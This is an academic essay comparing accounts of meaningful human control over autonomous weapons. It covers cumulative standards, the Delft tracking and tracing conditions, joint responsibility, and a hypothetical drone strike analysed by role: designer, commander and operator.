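Several layers of control offer the most protection when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the developers, the legal reviewers and the commander would each catch 90 per cent of the errors that could lead to an unlawful attack. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that an error gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Now suppose the reviewers rely entirely on the developers' test data and miss whatever the developers missed. The probability rises to one in a hundred. If the commander also relies on that data and misses the same errors, it rises to one in ten, the same as with the developers alone.

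The figures are invented, but the dependence is realistic. Sanders notes that a legal review of an autonomous weapon relies on testing data and on information from the weapon's developers. The Lieber Institute proposes involving reviewers from the beginning. Reviewers who help shape a design will understand it better, but they may also share its designers' assumptions. The number of people who approved a weapon is therefore weak evidence of control unless we also know what each of them checked independently.

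Sanders is sympathetic to the system but sees two ways it could fail. Because it mostly describes what modern militaries already do, a government could adopt the label, spend nothing on the particular problems of autonomy and declare its weapons under control. Accountability could also become diffuse, with everyone assuming that someone else is responsible for compliance with the law. She wants Australia to spell out each person's responsibilities and says that success depends on how rigorously individual standards are set and nested across the system.

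Her remedy makes separate standards part of the cumulative one. Without a standard for each stage, nobody can tell which uses that stage was supposed to exclude, so the sets U1 to Un are not well defined. Australian doctrine already works partly in this way. Devitt and Copeland quote guidance that makes each military leader responsible for pursuing goals ethically and lawfully: "There are no exceptions." A commander could hardly answer a charge of recklessness by citing the quality of the weapons review. The cumulative test keeps these individual duties and adds a check on whether they fit together.

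### Can early control replace control during an attack?

If the test is only whether U lies within L, an operator could contribute nothing. Once the developers, reviewers and commander have excluded every unlawful use, the operator can permit anything and the overlap will stay within the law. Australia's approach openly accepts part of this result. According to Sanders, good design and suitable limits on deployment could let a fully autonomous weapon carry out lethal strikes lawfully, with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. A commander still makes that decision, but hours or days may pass before the weapon fires.

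Article 36 raised this concern in a letter to the British government about a later working paper on the human role in autonomous warfare. The organisation acknowledged that people should interact with a weapon throughout its life cycle, but feared that the British view of control might focus too much on early research and development. It asked for more attention to maintaining control during operations.

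Chengeta (2020), in *A Critique of the Canberra Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes a legal argument for the same concern. He argues that proportionality requires value judgements machines cannot make and that attackers must take precautions continuously, so the law already prohibits any design that stops human operators from making these assessments throughout an attack. He also rejects the Canberra group's claim that people cannot delegate responsibility to machines. In his view, someone who designs a machine to make every critical decision without human control has delegated responsibility to it, even if wrongly. He would change the principle to say that people should not delegate responsibility to machines.

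His argument is stronger on this point. People may stop exercising their responsibility even though a machine cannot take it on, just as parents can leave a small child in charge of a baby although the child cannot really take charge. The Canberra group can still insist that the people who delegated remain answerable. Holding them answerable would assign blame after an attack but would not put anyone in a position to prevent one.

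The objection also draws on a distinction between "control by design" and "control in use", which several delegations made in Geneva in March 2019. In his statement to the UN discussions on autonomous weapons, Moyes (2019) explained that control by design concerns how a system functions in the abstract. A developer can make a weapon ignore anything without a tank's radar signature. But no design decision can take account of a family sheltering beside a particular tank at a particular time unless the weapon can detect the family and respond correctly.

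In the notation above, L should be L(t), because the set of lawful uses changes over time. It changes because, as Sanders herself says, the military value of a strike varies with the situation, the time and the location. Restrictions set before launch may be lawful at noon but unlawful by three o'clock, after a unit has surrendered or refugees have reached the road, so either someone has to update them or the weapon has to stop.

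But this doesn't show that an operator must approve every attack. A commander could confine the weapon to a stretch of open sea for twenty minutes, where little is likely to change, or the developer could design it to shut down when it loses contact with its operator. Early control can substitute for later control to the extent that the people exercising it can foresee the circumstances of the attack, and they can foresee very little when the weapon operates in a town for several days.

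Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for ICRAC, raise an objection that better foresight would not answer. They hold that human control must also support accountability and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, physical integrity and property. Training and design can improve the quality of human involvement, but the more crucial problem, they argue, is which powers of control to reserve exclusively for human operators. They use a phrase from Estonia and Finland to locate this problem at a person's last interaction with the weapon before it delivers force. If they are right, showing that U lies within L could never be enough, because that would establish only that the attacks are lawful. A defender of the Australian system can reply that the commander who deploys the weapon is a moral agent too. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much the commander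 knew about the people the weapon would later attack.

### Adding a minimum at the point of use

Supporters of a cumulative standard can answer the main objection by requiring some control from the people who use the weapon, however much control others have exercised. The earlier scores of 9, 9 and 0 would then fail the standard. Nothing in the Australian system rules out this requirement, since training, rules of engagement and targeting directives already concern the weapon's use.

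Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would not secure this minimum, because it excludes only operators who contribute nothing. Suppose the required product is 80 and the operator's score is listed last. Scores of 9, 9 and 1 pass with 81, although an operator who scores 1 may do little more than press a button when a light comes on, while scores of 5, 5 and 3 fail with 75, although that operator contributes more. To exclude an operator who scores 1, the standard needs a separate minimum for the operator that other people's high scores cannot offset.

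With that threshold, the standard is no longer purely cumulative. In the notation of the three readings, the combination of c1 to cn must reach T, and the operator's contribution must also reach its own threshold. The second requirement is a separate standard for one actor and needs its own justification. How much an operator must know about a target depends on the operator's legal duties and on why human judgement matters during an attack, so no calculation about the whole chain can establish it.

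A minimum standard for human control in use also implies one for design. Chengeta accepts that control in use depends on the context, but he wants a fixed minimum for control by design, especially for the functions that select and attack targets. Legal reviewers could then test weapons against it. The Canberra group had deliberately set aside the question of whether autonomous weapons are legitimate, following the Montreux Document, which did the same for private fighters in war. Chengeta replies that such fighters can obey humanitarian law even if states disapprove of them, but a weapon may be illegal in itself, as ICRAC had argued in 2018. For example, if the law requires an operator to be able to call off an attack, a weapon with no means of doing so fails that requirement before anyone deploys it.

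The cumulative test is still useful once these minimums are in place, because it can reveal gaps between actors like the one in the ferry case. A mixed standard would keep this check on the whole chain and would also prevent good laboratory work from excusing ignorance among the people who use the weapon.

A cumulative standard would still have to specify who must meet the minimum for use. Under the Australian approach, a commander could meet it when deploying the weapon. Chengeta would require operators to keep making judgements while the attack continues. The difference may be small for a weapon that searches open water for twenty minutes. But if the weapon circles a town for a week, the commander can judge little on the first day about whom it will attack on the seventh.

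## The Delft account: at least one person who can answer for the outcome

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, argue that meaningful human control over a weapon requires at least one person who designed or used it to be able to understand both the weapon and their own responsibility for what it does. This condition does not tie control to a particular role, whereas a minimum at the point of use ties it to the commander or the operator.

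Their theory comes from the philosophy of free will. Fischer and Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger in the street may recognise the reason to help and still be unable to go outside, so the process does not respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed person responds to someone else's reasons, so the process is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt the two requirements to it as "tracking" and "tracing".

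### Tracking

Tracking requires a weapon to be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The weapon has to detect the facts that matter and then behave as the relevant people have reason to want. The two philosophers adapt this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it depends on what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose a commander relies on a weapon's sensors to learn whether children are near a target. The sensors track the children's presence if they would report children whenever any were there, and only then. To track the commander's reasons as well, the weapon would have to hold its fire when it detected children.

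Good test results can hide a failure of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It classified new pictures correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking can also fail when equipment passes to a new crew. A fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for one that doesn't.

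The definition does not specify whose reasons count, as long as they are human. A weapon might be under control even if it does not do what its operator wants, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers.

A weapon can be under human control in this sense and still be used to commit a crime. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. Both conditions hold, because the weapon tracks the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and the commander is clearly culpable. In the notation used for the Australian system, the permitted uses U may extend well beyond the lawful uses L. The Delft conditions are meant to ensure that someone can answer for an attack, and other rules have to ensure that the attack is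 lawful.

### What tracing requires of one person

Philosophers use the idea of tracing for cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car but is still responsible for the crash, because the responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. The Delft theory extends this idea to cases involving several people and a machine.

Tracing requires "at least one human agent in the design history or use context" who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the weapon can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later add that at least one person must have both kinds of understanding "at the same time".

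Let Ai mean that person i can understand the weapon and its effects, and let Bi mean that person i can understand their own responsibility for them. Tracing requires a single person with both:

∃i (Ai ∧ Bi)

It is not enough that one person has the first and someone else has the second:

(∃i Ai) ∧ (∃j Bj)

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example that passes only the weaker test. A weapon's programmers know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse the weapon, but "no agent satisfies the tracing condition", which creates a responsibility gap.

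The words "in a position to understand" make the condition easier to meet. A commander who had a clear manual but never opened it was still in a position to understand the weapon. The account is less clear about commanders who could recognise their responsibility but don't. Their case seems to satisfy the definition, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that a weapon may be outside meaningful control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own.

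They present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so a weapon that meets both may still not be under meaningful control. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) omits this qualification and applies the full at-least-one standard, treating control as present as long as both conditions apply for some of the many people involved.

In practice, the most likely candidate is the commander. The Delft philosophers discuss Roorda's argument that commanders keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures, even if no human takes part at the moment of attack. They agree that control doesn't require closeness in space or time, whereas Chengeta demands human input in real time. But they doubt that following procedures is enough. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed what a general would need to consider before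 deploying such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A procedure can require a general to assess all of this, but it doesn't ensure that the general is able to.

### A designer and a commander who each know half

Suppose a designer knows that a weapon sometimes mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, but does not know where it will be used. A commander knows that farmers are harvesting in a valley, but believes the weapon can recognise a tractor. Both accept that they may have to answer for what it does. The commander sends the weapon into the valley, where it destroys a tractor and kills the driver.

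Control looks sufficient under a cumulative standard that only adds up what people know, because the designer and the commander together know everything that matters. This is clearly the wrong result, since nobody put the two pieces of knowledge together. If an assessor instead asks, as in the Australian system, which attacks were still possible under everyone's combined restrictions, they will find that control was insufficient, because nobody had ruled out attacks on tractors.

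Separate standards draw attention to the warning that never reached the commander. If the designer reported the flaw but the manufacturer left it out of the manual, the manufacturer failed, and the designer and commander may both have done enough. If the manual contained the warning, the commander failed.

If someone must understand what the weapon will do in this valley, the at-least-one standard is not met, because neither the designer nor the commander does. But the Delft definition mentions only "the possible effects in the world". A designer who knows that the weapon might kill a farmer somewhere arguably understands its possible effects. The attack would then be traceable to the designer, even if the commander knew very little. The stricter reading fits the purpose of tracing better, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people in the chain who can take active steps to prevent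 harm. The designer could have corrected the flaw but could not have kept the weapon out of this valley. Even on the looser reading, the weapon fails the Delft account as a whole, because it doesn't track the difference between a tractor and an armoured vehicle.

A single sentence from the designer to the commander would change the result for tracing, because the commander would then understand the weapon, the valley and their own responsibility. That would meet the at-least-one standard, even if the operator watching the screen knew nothing about tractors or the harvest. Separate standards would still require the operator to know enough to recognise a mistake.

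The Delft philosophers do assign duties to other people, although the definition of tracing leaves them out. They discuss airliners with collision-avoidance systems that steer them away from nearby aircraft. Before flying, the pilot must check that the system will let pilots do what they ought to do, or rely on others who have inspected it. Designers must make this check possible without undue difficulty. If a pilot is unable to avoid a collision through no fault of their own, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

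### Properties that a design team can check

Because tracking and tracing are hard to use as engineering requirements, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four properties that a team can examine while developing a system. The group, which includes van den Hoven, illustrates them with automated cars and software that scores job interviews. The right-hand column below applies them to the weapon in the valley.

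| Property | What it requires | A check on the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | An explicit account of where the system can operate and where it ought to, with limits that keep it there | Do the limits exclude farmland during a harvest? |
| Compatible representations | People and software work from matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits | Does the display show when a match is doubtful? |
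| Ability and authority | People have the means and the power to act on their responsibility | Can the commander recall the weapon in time? |
| Explicit links | A record connects what the system does to decisions by people aware of their responsibility | Does a log show who approved the target profile? |

The property of ability and authority includes an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

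People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to do, and should have authority only over what they are able to do. A commander who is authorized to recall a weapon but has no working radio link cannot use that authority, so it would be unfair to blame the commander for failing to recall it.

The explicit links run in two directions. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications should be aware at the time of their responsibility for it, and investigators should be able to work back from an outcome to the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that this may be more demanding than the 2018 version of tracing, but they consider it necessary for checking whether tracing holds. They expect moral understanding from at least everyone whose decisions about design, deployment or use have moral implications. The requirement now covers every person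 who makes such a decision instead of just some person, which brings it much closer to separate standards. The change is sensible, because a team can hardly verify in advance that one unnamed person in the chain will understand enough.

The four properties come in degrees, and the group regards them as necessary but not sufficient. How much of each is enough must be judged case by case. Some engineers have tried to measure control more precisely. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a model for automated driving that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. He also finds it striking that a 2022 framework for autonomous weapons includes no human agent except the operator. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) turns the Delft conditions into scored dimensions. Understanding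 and prediction represent tracking, an audit dimension represents tracing, and the ability to override the weapon has the most weight.

The 2018 theory makes both conditions necessary, so a scored version needs a separate minimum for each. Otherwise, an excellent override could make up for a missing audit trail. A single score can also hide whose reasons a system tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can track "proximal" reasons, which concern the immediate task, impeccably and still fail to track "distal" ones, which concern the task's wider purpose. For example, a weapon might hit exactly what its operator selected and still defeat the aim of the mission.

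### Miller's joint responsibility

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) starts with people acting together instead of looking for one person with the right understanding. He defines a joint action as one in which each participant intentionally does their own part and correctly believes that together they will achieve an aim that each has only because the others do.

In his simplest example, an analyst studies drone footage and judges that a man is planting a bomb, and an operator relies on that judgement and fires. The operator would not fire without the report, and the analyst would not send it without expecting the operator to act. They share the aim of killing the man if and only if they know that he is planting a bomb. Each is responsible for their own action and, jointly with the other, for the killing.

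On Miller's account, the operator and the analyst are both responsible for the whole killing, whereas a sum would divide it between them, perhaps 60 per cent for the operator and 40 per cent for the analyst. Joint responsibility also differs from a set of separate duties. The analyst's duty is to judge the footage correctly and the operator's is to hit the right target, and either can do their duty while the other fails. Joint responsibility attaches to what they bring about together, so neither could have it alone. It can therefore cover harm that falls outside the duties of any single role, if the people in those roles jointly failed to prevent something they should have foreseen.

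Miller holds that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are morally responsible if it causes unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. In the valley case, the designer knew about the tractors, so the commander's ignorance would not excuse the designer.

The extension is harder to defend than the drone example, because a programmer and a commander who have never met may share no aim beyond making the weapon work. Miller can rely on joint omissions, such as a shared failure to pass on a known danger, but people can jointly omit something only if they could have done it together.

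People can be jointly responsible for releasing a weapon that none of them adequately controls, so joint responsibility is not a further test of control. For control, Miller also requires the people in charge to understand the weapon's use, be competent to operate it, and work in roles and with equipment that let them exercise moral judgement. He would prohibit weapons that nobody can override after activation, but he accepts some that select and attack targets under the supervision of a person who can override them.

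### Does sharing leave nobody fully answerable?

The worry about dilution that delegates raised in Geneva also applies to joint responsibility. If everyone in the weapons chain is responsible for a death, perhaps nobody is fully answerable for it.

Miller's account contains a reply, although he does not address the objection in these terms. Each participant is individually responsible for the outcome, so pointing to the others is no excuse. Armed forces can also redesign roles to give their holders responsibilities that nobody had before, and can discipline those who fail. Commanders are usually liable to heavier punishments than their subordinates. Miller also separates moral from institutional responsibility. A whole drone crew may be morally responsible for a killing while the rules make the commander alone answerable for it within the institution.

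Joint responsibility deals well with excuses after an attack, but less well with prevention. Two people who are each responsible for the whole outcome may still each expect the other to check for tractors. Redesigned roles could solve this by requiring the designer to report known errors and the commander to confirm having read the report. Those would be separate standards, and joint responsibility would be the reason people who meet them should still care about the outcome. They also depend on armed forces being willing to create and enforce such roles. *A Moral Bind?*, an article on autonomous weapons and "institutional reality", criticizes philosophers for neglecting such matters.

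Wood (2024), replying to an article by Isaac Taylor on collective responsibility and AI, thinks there is less of a puzzle, because in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. The Delft philosophers could reply with their example of badly trained commanders, who decided to deploy a weapon they could not understand. Wood's position is stronger where the commanders could have obtained the training or refused to use the weapon, because their ignorance then results from their own choice, like the drunk driver's incapacity.

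Collective responsibility can also mean that an armed force is itself responsible, in addition to its members. An army can pay compensation and change its procedures long after the people involved have left. Miller mostly reserves moral responsibility for human beings, but he allows that the law might hold a military unit liable, even criminally, because its members were jointly responsible. The unit could include people whose only failure was not reporting what others had done. Such liability would not satisfy the Delft definition of tracing, which requires an individual human being. An army might compensate the tractor driver's family in full even if nobody in it had understood what the weapon would do in that valley.

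## A hypothetical drone strike: what control means for designers, commanders and operators

An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects what it classifies as enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area. It predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and sends its operators an alert and a request to authorise a strike before then. With three seconds left, the operator is still deciding whether to approve the request. With one second left, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die.

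The legal scholar Lena Trabucco invented this strike for an article published by West Point's Modern War Institute. She expects the public to ask whether the operator had meaningful human control, and thinks this is the wrong question because it ignores the people who designed the drone and the campaign planner who sent it there. In 2025 she followed up with a three-part series in *International Law Studies*, with one part each on designers, commanders and operators. She asks who makes decisions at each stage, when they make them, and how those decisions affect the weapon's performance. She describes what each role involves but sets no thresholds, so turning her descriptions into tests of control goes beyond her work.

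### What the drone did when no answer came

The scenario leaves out how the drone was meant to respond to silence. It may have treated silence as consent. Or it may not have needed consent, because the planner had already authorised strikes in remote areas and the request only gave the operator a chance to object. A malfunction is also possible, though the planner's authorisation makes it less likely. If the drone worked as intended, the operator had only a limited time to veto the strike, even though the message looked like a request for approval.

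This difference changes what a careful operator should do. If the drone waits for approval, taking more time is the cautious choice, and at worst the vehicle gets away. If the drone fires unless someone stops it, taking more time has the same effect as approving. An operator who had misunderstood the setting could let the strike happen while still carefully deciding whether to approve it.

ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* object to any attack that goes ahead unless a human intervenes, because such attacks undermine legal presumptions that protect civilians, such as the presumption that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. An operator who is still deliberating after twelve seconds is presumably in doubt, but the drone attacked by default. The objection is weaker for a system that shoots down incoming rockets, since holding fire there also puts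 people at risk. In Trabucco's scenario, the drone could have held its fire and kept following the vehicle.

The scenario also doesn't specify who the six people were. If they were in the vehicle, the drone had misidentified them, and investigators would start with its training data and tests. If they were bystanders, the identification may have been correct, and the problem was where and when the drone fired. At 60 kilometres an hour, an assumed but plausible speed, the vehicle would be 250 metres from a residential area fifteen seconds before reaching it and about 17 metres away one second before, too close to be called "remote" in any practical sense. Waiting until the last second gave the operator the most time to think, but it also meant that the drone fired when the vehicle was closest to the houses.

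### What developers can control

Developers choose the drone's training data, its software architecture, the tests it has to pass and the display its operators see. Trabucco explains why these choices matter legally in *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, a Just Security article summarising her series. A system trained on unrepresentative data may systematically misidentify targets, which undermines distinction, and a badly designed interface may overload operators or bias them towards one answer. In an example from her earlier article for the Modern War Institute, one display reports a 95 per cent probability that the target is an enemy, and another emphasises the 5 per cent probability that it is not. The information is the same, but an operator may approve the strike with one display and refuse it with the other.

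Developers have months or years to make these decisions, and each decision affects every drone of that type. They can find out how often the drone mistakes a family car for a military vehicle, at least in the conditions they test. But they cannot know who is in this particular car or stop this strike.

It is therefore fair to judge developers on whether they tested the drone in conditions like those where the armed forces plan to use it, gave it a defensible response to silence, and told the people deploying it about its errors and default settings. They could pass this test even though six people died, and would fail it if they left the response to silence out of the manual, whether or not the drone ever hit the wrong target.

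Trabucco wants lawyers involved from the start, because otherwise engineers make decisions about legal compliance through their technical choices. For example, software that sends a request needs a rule for what to do if no reply arrives, and an engineer might treat this as an ordinary timeout. On an armed drone, that rule determines whether an operator's doubt puts civilians or the mission at risk.

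### What commanders can control

The campaign planner is the commander in this scenario because they introduced the drone into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places. Trabucco thinks the debate often overlooks such decisions, although they can have more effect than a last-minute intervention. Commanders can limit a weapon to a defined area, a period of time or certain categories of military objective. They also train the unit that uses it, oversee updates and may need to arrange a new legal review if the system changes substantially.

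Suppose the planner had prohibited strikes within 500 metres of housing. At the assumed speed, the vehicle was already 250 metres from the housing when the alert arrived, so the drone could not have fired, however slowly the operator decided. The planner could have made that rule weeks earlier without knowing anything about the vehicle.

The planner does need to know about the drone, however. Trabucco argues in Just Security that commanders don't have to write code, just as they don't need a deep understanding of the physics of bombs, because experts can give them the relevant information. The comparison is limited because bombs usually miss in familiar ways, whereas image-recognition software can fail for reasons nobody thought to check. One program, for example, recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Experts cannot warn commanders about such errors until someone finds them. Trabucco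 accepts that no testing can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts.

Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) puts knowledge first for both commanders and operators. Both need to thoroughly understand the weapon's functions and effects, and to know the situation on the ground and what other objects are in the target area. Commanders usually have much more time than operators to acquire this knowledge, so their ignorance is harder to excuse.

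The planner exercised control if they learned what developers and testers could tell them, including how the drone would respond to silence, and then set limits that reduced the remaining risk to civilians to an acceptable level. Deciding to deploy the drone is not enough, since somebody makes that decision for every weapon.

### What operators can control

In Trabucco's account, operators guide the weapon by authorising updates or adjustments, observe what it does in real time, and terminate an attack that risks breaking the law or departing from the mission. She does not require them to approve every attack. In her article for the Modern War Institute, she argues that such a requirement would count as control but would remove one of the main advantages of autonomy.

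How much an operator can do depends on the time available. Let W be the time between the alert and the shot, d the delay before the alert appears on the screen, r the time needed to read it, and s the time the operator's answer takes to reach the drone. The operator can then deliberate for

D = W − d − r − s

If the drone sends its alert as soon as it makes the prediction, W is about 14 seconds. With invented values of 1 second for d, 4 for r and 1 for s, the operator has 8 seconds. If checking the video for civilian passengers takes 20 seconds, even the best operator will not finish in time.

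The operator cannot change most of these quantities. Developers influence the delays and how quickly someone can read the display, and a commander could increase W by requiring the drone to send its alerts earlier. The operator's control therefore depends partly on how well other people have done their jobs. It also depends on staying attentive through hours of waiting, which is hard, and on resisting the tendency to defer to a machine. For these reasons, Trabucco concludes that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone in the weapons chain.

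A test for operators should begin with their circumstances: whether the display showed what mattered, whether they had enough time to judge it, and whether an order to stop would have worked. Only then does it make sense to ask whether the operator acted with reasonable care. In the scenario, the operator probably lacked control without having done anything wrong. Under any separate standard, a person can have less control than required without breaching a duty, and the breach may belong to whoever gave them an impossible task.

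### Why one test does not fit every role

McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention* gives a legal reason for using different tests. Humanitarian law does not explicitly require any specific type or degree of human intervention, but people must be able to intervene enough to meet the legal obligations they normally have in an operation. A commander's obligations differ from an operator's, so the control each needs also differs.

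Applying one test to everyone creates a practical problem. Trabucco's article for the Modern War Institute proposes that control must affect the weapon's behaviour to count as meaningful. This is a sensible objection to Article 36, which includes accountability after an attack as an element of control. But the test is useless for developers. Everything they write affects the weapon's behaviour, so they would always pass, as they do in Crootof's imaginary State Z.

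An operator can reasonably be required to verify the target and be able to call off the attack, but a developer who finished work two years earlier could not meet that requirement. Developers can reasonably be required to test the weapon under realistic conditions, which no operator could do in eight seconds.

A test is therefore useful only if people in that role can either pass or fail it. If Ti is the test for role i, then

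0 < P(pass Ti | role i) < 1

If the probability is one, everyone in the role passes, so the test cannot distinguish careful work from careless work. If it is zero, nobody can pass, so the test gives them no reason to be careful. A test that fails this check cannot guide anyone, though one that passes may still be unfair or too lenient.

Even if each role has its own test, the work must still be divided among the roles. UNIDIR's *Human Machine Interfaces* (2022) distinguishes control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and control through interaction between people and the machine during use. These overlap, so they cannot simply be assigned one to each role. Developers may make the weapon's response to silence a permanent parameter or let commanders choose it for each mission. If nobody assigns that choice, each group may reasonably believe that the other has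 made it.

Trabucco wants states to specify who exercises judgement, when and where. She describes control as a chain of judgements. In her article for the Modern War Institute, she denies suggesting that all the stages together amount to control, though the chain can sound like a cumulative standard. She also denies that control is located at one stage more than the others. Her approach is closest to separate standards, but it has no thresholds for judging whether the planner in her own scenario did enough.

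### Changing the level of control with the weapon and its setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini also give the human operator three functions, but theirs explain why human control is needed. The operator acts as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive damage. The operator also makes criminal responsibility possible if the weapon breaks the law, and keeps decisions about people's lives with a moral agent. These last two functions were the basis of their objection to relying on good design alone.

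All three functions must always be fulfilled, but the amount of control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
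4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

They would require level 1 or 2 by default, and allow less control only for exceptions that states had agreed on internationally. Level 3 might be enough for a target that people had chosen during planning, or in a place without civilians, such as the high seas. Level 4 might be acceptable only for weapons that defend against objects such as incoming missiles. They generally exclude level 5, unless tight limits on time and area make the targeting decisions reliably traceable to people.

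Trabucco's drone appears to operate at level 3 because it requests approval, but in practice it is at level 4. Its target is a vehicle with people in it, found by chance and heading for houses, so none of the exceptions applies. Under the default rule, the operator would have had to choose the target, and the operator's failure to respond could never have led to a strike.

A later chapter by Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by the human operator's role in controlling them. The drone in the scenario moves from the second category to the first during a single attack, because it supports a human decision for fourteen seconds and then attacks without one. An operator trained to use a decision-support system might not expect that change.

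Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal has most difficulty with cases where an operator can fulfil one function but not another. An operator with eight seconds to decide can easily be blamed for a mistake but cannot reliably prevent one, and so becomes a moral crumple zone. Amoroso and Tamburrini can reply that the functions must be fulfilled together, so a person who cannot act as a fail-safe should not be there to take responsibility. It is less clear why one operator should perform all three functions. In the scenario, the planner could be criminally responsible for setting careless limits while the operator acts as the fail-safe.

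Their default would also slow armed forces down, and speed is one reason they want autonomy. But it would be easier to apply than a general demand for "context-appropriate" control, because a commander would know before the mission which level was required.

### Can limits set in advance be enough?

Wood (2026) argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. Control requires people in the policy loop, but Wood thinks it can be meaningful without anyone in the firing loop.

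People can use the policy loop to rule out many outcomes. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. If an anti-tank weapon can't distinguish a tank from a bulldozer, commanders can keep it away from construction sites, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out with heavy machinery. They can also require several sensors to agree before it fires. Wood adds that the people deploying the weapon must understand it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and to set suitable limits. He would probably exclude weapons that keep learning in the field.

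Wood's argument relies on comparisons with ordinary weapons. If control required supervision until impact, then long-range artillery, fire-and-forget missiles and anti-tank mines would be inherently problematic. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade but not who is inside. Wood argues that even someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and uses that control negligently.

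On this view, the planner may have had meaningful control over the drone and used it badly. As with the Delft conditions, establishing control would then show who can be blamed, but little about whether civilians were safe.

The comparisons also weaken as more time passes between the human decision and the attack. A grenade explodes within seconds in a building the soldier can see, whereas the planner's authorisation covered vehicles that nobody had yet observed and may have been weeks old. Wood accepts that greater distance in time and space is likely to require more extensive precautions, but denies that distance alone removes control. His disagreement with Amoroso and Tamburrini is therefore partly about how much people can foresee, which varies between missions. If the planner did not know that the drone would fire when no answer came, Wood's own condition of competence would probably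 not be met.

Wood is more worried about some systems that leave the final decision to a person. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which people offload it. Decision-support software can become the second kind, because it makes a recommendation before the person has formed a view, and people may then defer to it. The operator in the scenario is in that position. If Wood is right, removing the request for approval might not have reduced human control, and it might have made the planner consider the limits more carefully. But the operator was also best placed to notice the civilians nearby.

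*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) also places the important decisions before deployment. The chapter proposes "advance control directives" that people would prepare before using an autonomous system, to give its later actions a legitimate basis in command. It opens with Peter Asaro's 2012 requirement that the person who verifies a target and initiates lethal force should have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and should be accountable for the decision.

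The operator had seconds to deliberate, while the planner may have had days. To use that extra time, a directive would have to specify how near to houses the drone could fire, what it should do if it received no answer, and who could change those instructions. The planner's permission to strike in "remote areas" left at least some of this open. "Command" describes the planner's task well, but it fits developers less well because they do not give orders to anyone using the weapon. A standard based on command therefore still needs another standard for design.

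### Command responsibility as a model

Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, takes a related approach in *Command Responsibility*, which defines meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. Under this definition, commanders must be able to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces. They must also be able to restrict at least where and when it operates, and to investigate when it does something unexpected.

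A weapon needs more restrictions as the risk to civilians increases. Miller imagines an anti-tank weapon that makes slightly more false identifications than a person would. A commander might use it on a stretch of road far from any town, at a quiet time of day, with roadblocks to keep civilians away. Closer to a town, the commander might also need to mark places that the weapon must not fire on. In the town, the weapon may need a human supervisor. Trabucco's drone struck at the edge of a residential area, so on this model the phrase "remote areas" was probably not restrictive enough.

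According to the article, commanders should also be able to instruct a supervised weapon in advance whether to continue or stop attacking if enemy jamming cuts off its communications. If the law requires human supervision in the circumstances, the instruction must be to stop. The same rule should apply when the operator is undecided, because in both cases the drone receives no answer. If the planner's mission needed a human supervisor to be lawful, letting the drone fire without an answer defeated the purpose of having one.

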